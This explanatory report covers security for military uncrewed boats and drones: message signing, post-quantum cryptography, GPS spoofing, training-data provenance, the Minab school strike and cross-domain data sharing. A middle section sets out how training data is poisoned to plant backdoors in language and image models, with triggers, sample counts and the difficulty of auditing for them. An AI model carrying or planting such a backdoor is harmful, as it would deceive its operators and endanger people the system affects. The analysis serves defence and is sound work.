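MAVLink signing does not encrypt messages, so an enemy in range can still read them. That may be acceptable for a cheap drone on a short flight. A unit that also wants secrecy has to add encryption, usually in the radio.

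### Certified and commercial encryption

The US military buys encryption in two broad ways. Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) separates "high assurance" devices, which the NSA must certify, from commercial products built on public standards. They compare roughly like this:

| | NSA-certified devices | Commercial products |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, because makers build specialised hardware in small numbers | Low, and often part of a radio or chip the buyer needs anyway |
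| Time | The NSA evaluates each design, which can take years | Laboratories check products against public standards; buyers can then order them off the shelf |
| Keys | Come from the NSA's own key system | Often come from the department's general system for digital identities |
| Handling | Trained custodians track each unit and report losses | Fewer restrictions on the hardware, though the keys still need protection |
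| Risk | The NSA accepts it if users follow its rules | The official who authorises the system accepts it |

Certified cryptographic devices suit expensive craft that carry long-lived secrets but are a poor fit for expendable ones. If a device cost $5,000, it would add half a percent to the price of a $1 million boat but raise the price of a $2,000 drone to $7,000. A military unit that loses drones every day would also have to report a missing cryptographic device every day.

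The choice is less clear-cut than it looks in the table, because the NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets users protect classified information with approved combinations of commercial products. Each combination must follow an NSA design, and the user must register it with the agency. But the Department of War expects updates to commercial technology inside complicated weapon systems to remain slow and costly. Buying the chip is quick, but somebody then has to fit it to a boat's radios, computers and key-loading equipment and test them together.

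### The move to quantum-resistant cryptography

The security of the most common digital signatures, and of the usual methods for two parties to agree on a key, depends on the difficulty of problems such as factoring very large numbers. Ordinary computers can't solve these problems in any useful time, but a large quantum computer could. Nobody is known to have built one big enough, and experts' forecasts of when that will happen vary widely.

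The threat to secrecy starts earlier, since an enemy can record traffic now and decrypt it later. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca makes this precise. If information must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the cryptography takes *y* years and a suitable quantum computer is *z* years away, the owner is already late when

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Later decryption hardly matters for a search order that is out of date within a week, but a description of how the patrol's sensors work might need to stay secret for ten years. If replacing the encryption takes five years, a machine able to break it could expose that description if built at any time before about 2041.

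An enemy must already have a quantum computer when it forges a signature, but a boat bought in 2027 may still be in service in the 2040s, and engineers often cannot change the part of it that checks signed software. The NSA therefore gives priority to signatures on firmware, the basic software built into a device. The dangers listed by the Department of War include forged software updates that carry hidden malware into weapons, and an enemy taking control of American systems. Under the Department's strategy, a system with new encryption but old authentication does not count as fully converted.

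Secret-key methods are much less exposed to quantum computers. The NSA considers the AES cipher safe against them with 256-bit keys, the same length as MAVLink's 32-byte key. MAVLink signing would still not meet the agency's rules, which require longer fingerprints than SHA-256 for general use. In 2024 the NSA preferred keys that two parties share in advance, as a temporary measure, to new public-key algorithms that nobody had yet validated. But outside certified devices, the 2026 strategy mostly rules out pre-shared keys as a route to quantum resistance and requires such solutions to be phased out by the end of 2030. The trouble with shared keys in the captured-boat example is one good reason to phase them out.

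The new signatures are large enough to delay orders on a jammed link. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 96 bytes, while ML-DSA-87, the general-purpose signature that the NSA has approved, takes 4,627. The jam-resistant link described earlier carried 12,600 bits a second, so the old signature would take about 0.06 seconds to send and the new one about 2.9 seconds. The longer delay is tolerable for a recall order but not for steering. The practical solution is to use the large signature once, when the link is good, to set up a temporary shared key for each boat, and then protect individual orders with short codes like MAVLink's.

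The American deadlines differ by type of system. National security systems, which include most military command networks and weapons, follow the NSA's list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0. A separate order from President Trump, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, covers other important federal systems.

| Deadline | Requirement | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases must comply with CNSA 2.0 | National security systems |
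| December 31, 2030 | Owners must phase out equipment that cannot support the new algorithms | National security systems and all Pentagon systems |
| December 31, 2030 | Agencies must use the new methods to agree on keys | Other high-value and high-impact federal systems |
| December 31, 2031 | Owners must actually use the new algorithms | National security systems and all Pentagon systems |
| December 31, 2031 | Agencies must use the new signatures | Other high-value and high-impact federal systems |

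The rules for national security and Pentagon systems allow exceptions. News accounts of the president's June order disagree on the date for the whole federal transition. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030, while *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) gives 2035. The order's text gives the two dates shown in the table.

The Department of War is starting from a weak position. In a memo, it announced that, as an initial step, it would find and report all the cryptography in every type of system across the department. An office cannot schedule the replacement of old signature checks until it knows which boats contain them.

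On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published the finding, made by one of its internal AI models, of a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems. Lattices are grids of points in many dimensions, and their mathematics underlies both ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the approved method for agreeing on keys. The attack does not break either standard, and it needs a large quantum computer. Otto reports that Anthropic told the public it was "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an outside panel that reviewed the work, expects the attack to improve but advised continuing the transition. The US standards agency, NIST, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

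Two days after Anthropic's announcement, NSA (2026) told owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the transition immediately. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin could not tell whether this referred to Anthropic's lattice work. The Record has since reported that Britain's cyber security agency considers the two separate.

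Agencies in Britain and Australia joined the call, along with eight large technology companies (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The companies included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (ABC News, 2026, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). Experts consulted by Geller saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too advised moving quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

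Although the new algorithms have just become slightly less trustworthy, there is still reason to move to them quickly, because quantum attacks that would break the older ones outright have been public since the 1990s. Combining an old algorithm with a new one would not help much against the lattice attack, since a quantum computer able to run it could probably break the old half as well. The NSA's guidance allows larger versions of old algorithms as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change, according to Matishak and Martin.

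The patrol's firmware has a better hedge, because the NSA also approves two signature methods, LMS and XMSS, that depend on fingerprint functions like SHA-256 instead of lattices. Each key can sign only a fixed number of times, and the signer must never reuse any of its one-time parts. These limits are awkward for thousands of daily orders but easy to meet for software releases. One medium-sized LMS key allows 1,024 signatures, enough for monthly updates for 85 years. For everything else, the boats need spare memory and processing power so that engineers can install a different algorithm later. The NSA asks buyers to require this at purchase and warns that some hardware may be impossible to update afterwards.

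### False positions and false time

A satellite navigation receiver measures when signals arrive from at least four satellites and uses the differences to calculate its position and the time. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of just over three microseconds can put the calculated position off by a kilometre.

Jamming drowns out these faint signals, so the receiver reports that it has no position and the boat can start its fallback at once. Spoofing gives the receiver a false position, and the boat continues in the wrong direction without detecting the error. In June 2017, a ship's master near the Russian port of Novorossiysk found that his receiver put him at an airport more than 30 kilometres away. He radioed other ships, and at least 20 had similar trouble, New Scientist reported. A sailor can easily tell that a position at an airport is wrong, but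 an uncrewed boat needs a rule that rejects any position on land. Even this rule would not catch a false position one kilometre away on open water.

Cryptography can also help show that a position is genuine. Military GPS satellites transmit a code that depends on a secret key, and an enemy without the key can't create a matching signal. Receivers need the key too, so it has to be distributed and kept secret. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a free alternative since 2025. Each satellite sends its navigation data with a short authentication code, then releases the key for checking that code a little later. By the time an enemy learns the key, it is too late to use it to forge a message. The receiver needs an independent clock, accurate to within seconds, to confirm that each code arrived before its key was released.

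Neither method fully solves the problem, because a receiver uses the arrival time of a signal as well as its contents. An enemy who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay can shift the calculated position while every code remains valid. Receivers can check for other warning signs, such as unusual strength, a sudden jump in time, or signals that all arrive from one direction when the satellites are spread across the sky. The patrol can also compare positions across its boats. A single false transmitter tends to give every receiver in range the same position, so the patrol should distrust a position that twenty boats suddenly all report.

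### Checking against inertial and visual navigation

An inertial unit contains accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. From a known starting point, it calculates where the craft has gone without receiving any signal, so an enemy can neither jam nor spoof it by radio. Its errors accumulate, however. A constant accelerometer error *a* produces a position error of

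*d* = ½ × *a* × *t*².

An error of one thousandth of *g*, the acceleration of gravity, is 0.0098 metres per second squared. Uncorrected, it gives about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Ten times the time produces a hundred times the error. Gyroscope errors grow faster still, because a unit that misjudges its tilt mistakes part of gravity for motion. A gyroscope drifting by one degree an hour adds less than two metres in the first minute but about 1.7 kilometres after ten. (Both formulas overstate the error over much longer periods, when the curvature of the Earth begins to matter.)

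The same growth limits how well an inertial unit can expose spoofing. Suppose the satellite position is normally accurate to 5 metres, and the boat raises an alarm when the satellite and inertial positions differ by more than three times their combined expected error, √(5² + *d*²). The smallest shift the alarm can catch grows from about 55 metres after one minute without correction to about 5.3 kilometres after ten minutes.

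Engineers usually limit inertial drift by continually correcting it with satellite positions. But if an enemy fakes the satellite position and moves it slowly enough, each correction pulls the inertial estimate along with it, and the two continue to agree. A safer design keeps a second inertial estimate that satellite signals never correct. Some other sensor can correct the drift in this second estimate, or an accelerometer a hundred times better would hold its error after ten minutes to 18 metres, at a much higher price.

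Cameras are the usual choice for drones. Software can match the view below with stored pictures of the ground, which gives a fresh position each time. It can also track how the ground moves between frames, but this gives only the distance travelled, so the position estimate drifts too. Fog and darkness interfere with both methods, and shelling or snow can make the stored pictures out of date. The pictures are also one more input that an enemy might corrupt before the drone departs.

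A camera has almost nothing to match over open water, so the patrol's six drones would have to rely on the coastline or on measuring their distance from the boats by radio. The boats can take radar bearings on headlands and compare the measured depth with a chart. Each of these methods is cruder than GPS, but an enemy trying to fool a boat that uses several of them has to make all the false readings agree.

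In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170, a stealthy US reconnaissance drone, which it says it captured by spoofing. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's communications and then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran while its autopilot was steering for its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

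The account is technically plausible in outline. A drone that returns home when it loses its link depends on knowing its position just when an enemy is active, and in 2012 a University of Texas team misled a small helicopter drone with false GPS signals in an authorised test. But that drone used civilian GPS, while a military aircraft would normally have encrypted signals and a good inertial unit. The engineer did not convincingly explain how Iran overcame both. In the Iranian footage, banners hid the underside of the aircraft, which would fit a rough landing caused by either a fault or deception. Neither government has published the flight data that could show which happened.

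## Tracing where training data, models and target data came from

A boat can check within a second that an order came from the station, but it has no similar check for whether its recognition model was trained on trustworthy pictures or whether its target list is still right. People ashore prepared the model and the list weeks or years earlier. Whoever approves them needs their provenance, a record of where data or a model came from and what people have done to it since.

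### One picture's path into a model

Suppose one of the hypothetical patrol's drones photographs a grey supply ship in March, and the picture helps to train the model that the boats carry in June. A full provenance record would gain an entry at each step:

| Step | What the entry contains | Who signs it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The image's digital fingerprint and the camera's identity | The camera | The ship is a decoy |
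| Time and place | The clock reading and satellite position | The camera | An enemy is spoofing the position |
| Cropping | Fingerprints of the old and new files, and a description of the edit | The analyst | The crop cuts off a telling detail |
| Labelling | The words "supply ship" and the labeller's name | The labeller | The ship is a tanker |
| Data set | The fingerprints of all 100,000 pictures | The data manager | The set has no pictures taken in fog |
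| Training run | Fingerprints of the data set, the code and the starting model | The training server | The starting model has a hidden flaw |
| Released model | The model file's fingerprint, version number and test results | The release officer | The tests missed something |

Each entry also includes the fingerprint of the one before it. If *E*ₖ is the content of entry *k* and H is a fingerprint function such as SHA-256, the entry's own fingerprint is

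*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁, *E*ₖ).

Someone who changes the position recorded in March therefore changes every later fingerprint, and would need all the later signers to sign again.

A valid signature on the capture entry proves that the file came from a device with that camera's key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true or still current. The camera will sign a photograph of a wooden decoy, and a 2012 picture of a naval base will still have a valid signature in 2026, even if the site has changed.

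The record is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the navy learns in July that an intruder used a contractor's account for two weeks in April. With a complete record, it can identify the 900 pictures that the account added or changed and the models trained on them, then remove those pictures and retrain the models. Without a complete record, it has to treat all 100,000 pictures as suspect.

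The training run is the hardest step to verify. Its entry in the record names the data set that the engineers claim to have used, but nobody can reliably confirm this from the finished model. Repeating the run is expensive and often produces a slightly different model, because processors working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order. When that happens, the two models' fingerprints don't match, even if everyone has been honest. In practice, trusting the entry means trusting the server that wrote it and the people who can log in to that server.

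### The allied guidance of May 2025

In May 2025 the NSA, the FBI, the US cyber security agency CISA and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommended much of this in *AI Data Security*, guidance whose intended readers include defence contractors and owners of national security systems. Its ten practices include keeping a signed log of changes that users can add to but not edit, checking data's fingerprints in storage and in transit, and having whoever revises a file sign the new version. The agencies also want those signatures to be quantum-resistant. They warn of poisoning, an insecure supply chain and data drift, in which the inputs a model receives in use gradually diverge from its training data.

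If the publisher of an image collection records each picture's fingerprint at the start, later users can detect whether a picture has been swapped. Swaps are possible because many large collections are lists of web addresses, and whoever trains a model downloads the pictures later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that some addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy the domains and put up different pictures. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 40,000 pictures, or 0.01 percent, of a collection of 400 million.

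The guidance is only advice. It concerns data used to train or operate AI systems, so an office that keeps a list of buildings for possible air strikes could easily conclude that the guidance doesn't apply to its list.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting false or manipulated examples in the data from which a model learns. Crude poisoning makes the model worse in general, which ordinary tests will reveal. A backdoor is much harder to find, because the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears. For example, an enemy might plant pictures of its own missile boats with an orange square on the deck, labelled "fishing boat". The model would still recognise unmarked missile boats, but it would classify any with an orange square as fishing boats.

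*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of a language model's training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more of it. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

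One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 were, even for the largest models, where they made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text. The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A plausible reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does not undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

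The team also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Phrases that resembled the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor, so a tester who tried a similar phrase would usually have missed it. More training on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly and unevenly. Anthropic limits the main finding to simple backdoors that set off low-stakes behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small beside today's leading models.

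The figure of 250 does not carry over to the patrol's recognition model, which learns from labelled pictures, trains on the same ones many times and has a far smaller training set. A visual trigger also has to work despite distance, glare and awkward angles, while a text trigger is reproduced exactly every time. But earlier research showed that a small number of poisoned images can be enough to plant a backdoor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, did so in face-recognition models with about 50 examples. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, needed 300 out of 3 million captioned images. Neither result establishes that the number stays constant as image models grow, so the patrol's engineers should treat poisoning as a real danger without relying on 250 as the threshold.

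### What an audit can find

Suppose 250 of the patrol's 100,000 training pictures are poisoned, or 0.25 percent, and an auditor inspects 400 at random. The chance that the sample contains even one of them is

1 − 0.9975^400 ≈ 0.63.

In 37 audits out of 100, then, there would be nothing for the auditor to find. In the other 63 the auditor must still recognise a poisoned picture on seeing it. If that happens with probability *r*, the chance of success falls to 1 − (1 − 0.0025*r*)^400:

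| Chance of recognising a poisoned picture | Chance that 400 pictures reveal one | Pictures needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | about 1,200 |
| 50% | 39% | about 2,400 |
| 10% | 10% | about 12,000 |

The bottom row may be the realistic one. A missile boat labelled "fishing boat" looks like an ordinary labelling mistake, and a set of 100,000 pictures may well contain hundreds of such mistakes. The orange square looks suspicious only to someone who has noticed it in several mislabelled pictures. Training data for large language models is even harder to audit by sampling. With poisoning as sparse as in the training data of the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, and documents of similar length, a sample of 400 would have roughly one chance in 1,500 of including a poisoned document.

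Provenance helps an auditor choose which pictures to inspect. Suppose 50 contractors each supplied 2,000 pictures and all 250 poisoned ones came from a single contractor. One in eight of that contractor's pictures is then poisoned, and a random sample of 25 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one poisoned picture. The auditor needs a reason to pick that contractor, though, such as a break-in or an unusual number of corrected labels. Checking 25 pictures from every contractor would take 1,250 inspections and be no more likely to find a poisoned picture than a random sample of 1,250 from the whole set.

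Engineers can also train a second model without data from some of the suppliers and run both models on the boat. If one of the excluded suppliers had introduced a backdoor, the two models would disagree when the trigger appeared, and the boat could send that picture to a person. Running both takes twice the computing power, and the boat's computer has little to spare.

### A substituted or altered model

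A trained model is a file of numbers. An attacker with access to the file can replace it or change the numbers directly, without tampering with the training data.

Fingerprints and signatures work well against this. Before loading June's model, each boat computes the file's fingerprint and checks the release officer's signature, much as it checks an order. The boat should also refuse any version older than the one it has, unless it receives a separate signed order to go back. Otherwise it could load last year's model, which still has a valid signature and whose weaknesses the enemy has had a year to study.

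A signature protects only against changes made after signing. Many developers start with a model published by another organisation and train it further on their own pictures. A backdoor in the original model may survive that training, and the release officer will then sign the backdoor along with the model. Some common file formats can also contain code that runs when the file is opened, so the computers at the pier should accept only formats that hold nothing but numbers.

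Engineers can create another gap by changing the model after signing it. To fit a model onto a boat's small computer, they usually compress it by rounding its numbers, which changes the fingerprint. If they signed only the laboratory version, the boat has no signed fingerprint for its compressed copy, so the compressed file needs its own entry, signature and tests. To guard against a stolen release key, a navy could require two officers to sign with separate keys.

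### Who can change a supplied model

A fingerprint is useful only to someone who has the file. Customers of large language models often don't have it, because the supplier runs the model on its own computers or a cloud company's. The supplier can also change the model between questions.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is partly about this kind of control. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). On September 25, 2026, two of three appeals judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk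 Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

Anthropic said in a March court filing by one of its executives that its staff cannot log in to a military system to alter Claude or switch it off. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, but the ruling against the company still stood in mid-November.

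Both sides are partly right, because a supplier's control over a model depends on whether it has been delivered. A company can't reach a copy of its model on a sealed network, but it decides how the next version will behave, and the Pentagon's 30-day rule would bring new versions in quickly. A supplier can also train a model before delivery to refuse certain tasks, and the customer may not find out until someone requests one. The same is true of Anthropic's competitors, so excluding one company does not remove the risk.

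A customer can read a written restriction on use before signing the contract, unlike a hidden change. To guard against hidden changes, the military can insist on holding the file, recording its fingerprint and testing each new version while the old one stays in service. These steps delay repairs and improvements.

### Stale target data and the school in Minab

A target entry can come from a trusted office with valid signatures and still send a missile to the wrong place because the site's use has changed since analysts last checked it. Suppose one site in 500 changes its use each year. Of 1,000 targets last checked seven years ago, about 14 would have changed (1 − 0.998^7 ≈ 1.4 percent). If analysts had checked them all within the past year, the expected number would be at most two.

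On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so most public information comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

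News reports largely agree that the target coordinates came from outdated data. On March 11 The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. It found that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the coordinates from old data provided by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) reported much the same from their own sources, though the outlets may have shared some of them. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016 and given a fence, bright paint and playgrounds, but the DIA still labelled it a military target, as Just Security explains.

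The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Colleagues reviewed the building several times, yet nobody corrected its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

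The note about the school never reached the commanders, but a more general warning did. CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders received database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but bypassed them and approved the strikes. Two sources said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform officers use to develop targets.

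Designers can learn more from the second failure. Linking the analyst's tool to the database would have fixed the first, but the age warning was already there and did not stop the strike. A stricter system would block any target that nobody had verified within, say, 90 days, unless a named officer signed a waiver for that one site. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Checking 1,000 targets at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts, but the attackers chose the date, so they could have done much of the work beforehand.

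The military can also test the intelligence behind a target, a step called target vetting, but this is optional. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command did so. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

The Pentagon has also been slow to learn from the strike. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid further mistakes. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the review. The investigator submitted findings in April, and the official attributed the delay since then to failures going back years and involving several layers of possible missteps.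 That explanation fits the other accounts, and it suggests that other entries in the database may have the same fault.

### Whether AI had a part in the strike

The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for finding targets and planning strikes, was in heavy use that day. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes that news reports have given for the strike on the school.

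There is little direct evidence for this. The military label dates from when the building belonged to the base, and Steckler says Maven has been in development only since 2017, so AI probably did not put the site on the list. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, analysts normally compile the list of such fixed targets over decades, military lawyers examine it, and people look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts and said Claude's role in Maven was to scan and summarise documents. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Some of these people may want to protect a programme they helped to build, and the description of Claude's role is hard to reconcile with the reports of 1,000 suggested targets. Only the unreleased investigation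 could settle whether Maven recommended or ranked the school that morning.

AI may still have contributed by raising the pace of targeting. According to an intelligence official cited by Steckler, the military could at first process fewer than 100 targets a day, then 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 once Claude was part of Maven. Spending half an hour checking each of 5,000 targets would take more than 300 analyst shifts a day. No public evidence shows that this speed led commanders to bypass the warnings, although "expediency" would be consistent with that.

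The military made such errors before it had these tools. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors.

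Software could also have caught the mistake. Albergotti notes that an internet search might have prevented the strike, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public maps automatically and send any mismatch to a person. This would take few resources and is probably worth doing, but it would save lives only if commanders could not bypass its warnings as easily as they did the last one.

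## Passing data between systems, classification levels and allies

The analyst who noticed the school in Minab recorded it in a tool that had no link to the target database, although both belonged to the same country. Data from the hypothetical patrol also has to pass between classification levels and between allies, because its drones use an unclassified network, its commanders use a classified one, and an allied navy has its own boats in the strait. Each time a correct report passes between these systems, it can lose a detail, arrive too late, or appear more certain than it was.

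### One sighting, four crossings

At 10:00 one of the patrol's drones photographs a grey ship, and its recognition model classifies the ship as a naval supply vessel with 80 percent confidence. The drone sends the picture with the ship's position, speed and heading and the time of the sighting. An ally's boat is near enough to take a closer look, but the report has to go through the patrol's classified command system first. The steps and delays here are invented:

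| Crossing | Translated | Inspected | Removed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone to shore station | The drone maker's format into a common one | The drone's signature | Fuel and engine data | 2 seconds |
| Station to classified command system | The picture into a fresh file | Every field, and the picture for malware | Free text and anything hidden in the picture file | 18 seconds |
| Command system to the ally's command system | The sender's security label into the ally's equivalent | The label, then the contents | The picture and the sensor's name | 12 minutes |
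| Ally's command system to the ally's boat | The ally's format into the boat's | The label again | All but type, position, speed, heading and time | 40 seconds |

The sighting report takes 13 minutes to arrive, during which a ship doing 15 knots covers 3.25 nautical miles. The ally's boat can allow for that movement if it has the original time of the sighting, 10:00. If a translator replaces that with the time of arrival, the boat will search about three nautical miles behind the ship.

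The main danger is malware when data moves up to the classified system and a leak when it moves back down. In this example, analysts have matched the sighting with a secret satellite image, so a release officer has to make sure that nothing sent to the ally reveals the image. That check accounts for nearly all of the delay.

### Formats, labels and gateways

Three tools make it possible to pass data between systems, classification levels and allies. A common message format sets which fields a report contains and what units they use. A security label marks how sensitive the report is and who may receive it, for example "Secret, releasable to Britain". A cross-domain gateway inspects and filters data passing between networks of different classification.

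Gateways, data formats and security labels work only in combination. A gateway can check a ship's speed automatically if the format defines where the speed goes and what values make sense, but a paragraph of free text usually needs a person to check it. The gateway can release a report based on its label only if nobody could have moved that label from a harmless file to a secret one. Binding prevents this by having the sender's software sign the label and the report's digital fingerprint together. As with provenance records, the signature does not show that the label is correct.

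However, filtering invalidates the drone's original signature, which no longer matches the report once the gateway removes the sensor's name. The gateway has to sign the edited version, and the ally's boat then relies on the gateway's signature. An enemy who took over the gateway could invent any sighting, so the command system should keep the signed originals for comparison.

### Which standards are current, and which are in use

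NATO members agree to common standards through standardisation agreements, or STANAGs. The main ones for this sighting, and an American counterpart for autonomy software, are:

| Standard | What it covers | Latest edition | State of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4586 | Control of uncrewed aircraft | April 2017 | In force, with conformance tests |
| STANAG 4817 | Command of uncrewed craft in the air, on land and at sea | Draft, as of October 2025 | Exercises and trials at sea |
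| STANAG 4774 | Content and structure of security labels | 2017 | In NATO's coalition profile; nations still testing |
| STANAG 4778 | Binding labels to data | 2017 | The same |
| A-GRA | Connection between autonomy software and aircraft | Kept by the US government | Flight tests |

STANAG 4586 is meant to let one nation's control station work with another's aircraft. It has five levels, from receiving the aircraft's data second-hand to full control, including launch and landing. The latest edition dates from April 5, 2017 (NATO, 2017). NATO's *Conformance Test Criteria for AEP-84* (2017) sets the tests and provides for a list of systems that pass. But many small drones use MAVLink instead, so a station built to the NATO standard needs a translator to work with them.

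STANAG 4817 is newer and covers more kinds of craft. It was in the last stages before ratification in October 2025, according to Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw*. NATO had already used it in Task Force X Baltic, a June 2025 experiment, to pass positions and contacts from uncrewed boats into Mainsail, the software its maritime command uses to monitor undersea cables. *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations*, from NATO's maritime research centre (CMRE), describes an exercise in which a system that complied with the standard connected more than 200 craft and sensors.

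NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) presents the Baltic experiment, which tracked hundreds of vessels a day, as proof that NATO can quickly combine national and commercial systems in one picture. The experiment is good evidence for common formats but weaker evidence for labels and gateways, which matter when some participants are not allowed to see everything. A commander involved told Naval News, in *NATO's Task Force X Baltic Demonstrates Multi-Domain Response*, that the challenge was to compile the picture consistently and merge it with a warship's own.

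The label standards are official but not yet in routine use. NATO lists the 2017 editions in its profile for Spiral 5 of Federated Mission Networking, the shared rules for coalition networks. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) allows labels to be bound to data in different ways and with different strengths, so a buyer still has to check how hard it would be to detach a label in a particular product. Switzerland was still testing labels for its planned military gateway in June 2026, according to Sommer's *CWIX 2026* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general reported in *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (DoD OIG, 2025) that the Pentagon had no standard for labelling data on the networks it shares with partners.

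The US Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA, separates the software that flies a mission from the aircraft, so that the government can buy them from different companies. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) reports that the Air Force put software from RTX Collins on General Atomics' YFQ-42 drone. Shield AI is the programme's other software supplier, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* promises software swaps "in hours rather than months". The flights show that mixing suppliers works, but software installed in hours may still need weeks of testing on the new aircraft. A-GRA also does not settle which ally may see what the drone finds.

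Close allies still lack common data formats in some areas. In March 2026, the United States and Britain signed a declaration of intent to create shared data standards for defences against drones (Scher, 2026, *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*).

### What translation can lose

A translator can produce a valid message with the wrong meaning. The patrol's drone measures the ship's speed as 7.7 metres per second, which is 15 knots. If the next system reads 7.7 as knots, after an hour it will place the ship more than seven nautical miles short of its true position. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter this way in 1999, when one program supplied figures in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds.

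Confidence is even easier to lose. If the ally's format has no field for it, "supply ship, 80 percent" becomes "supply ship", and the crew can't tell that one such report in five is wrong. Position error causes subtler trouble because systems express it differently. The drone might give 200 metres as a standard deviation, which means the ship is within about 490 metres 95 percent of the time. A system that reads 200 metres as the 95 percent radius will give the report six times the weight it should when averaging it with others.

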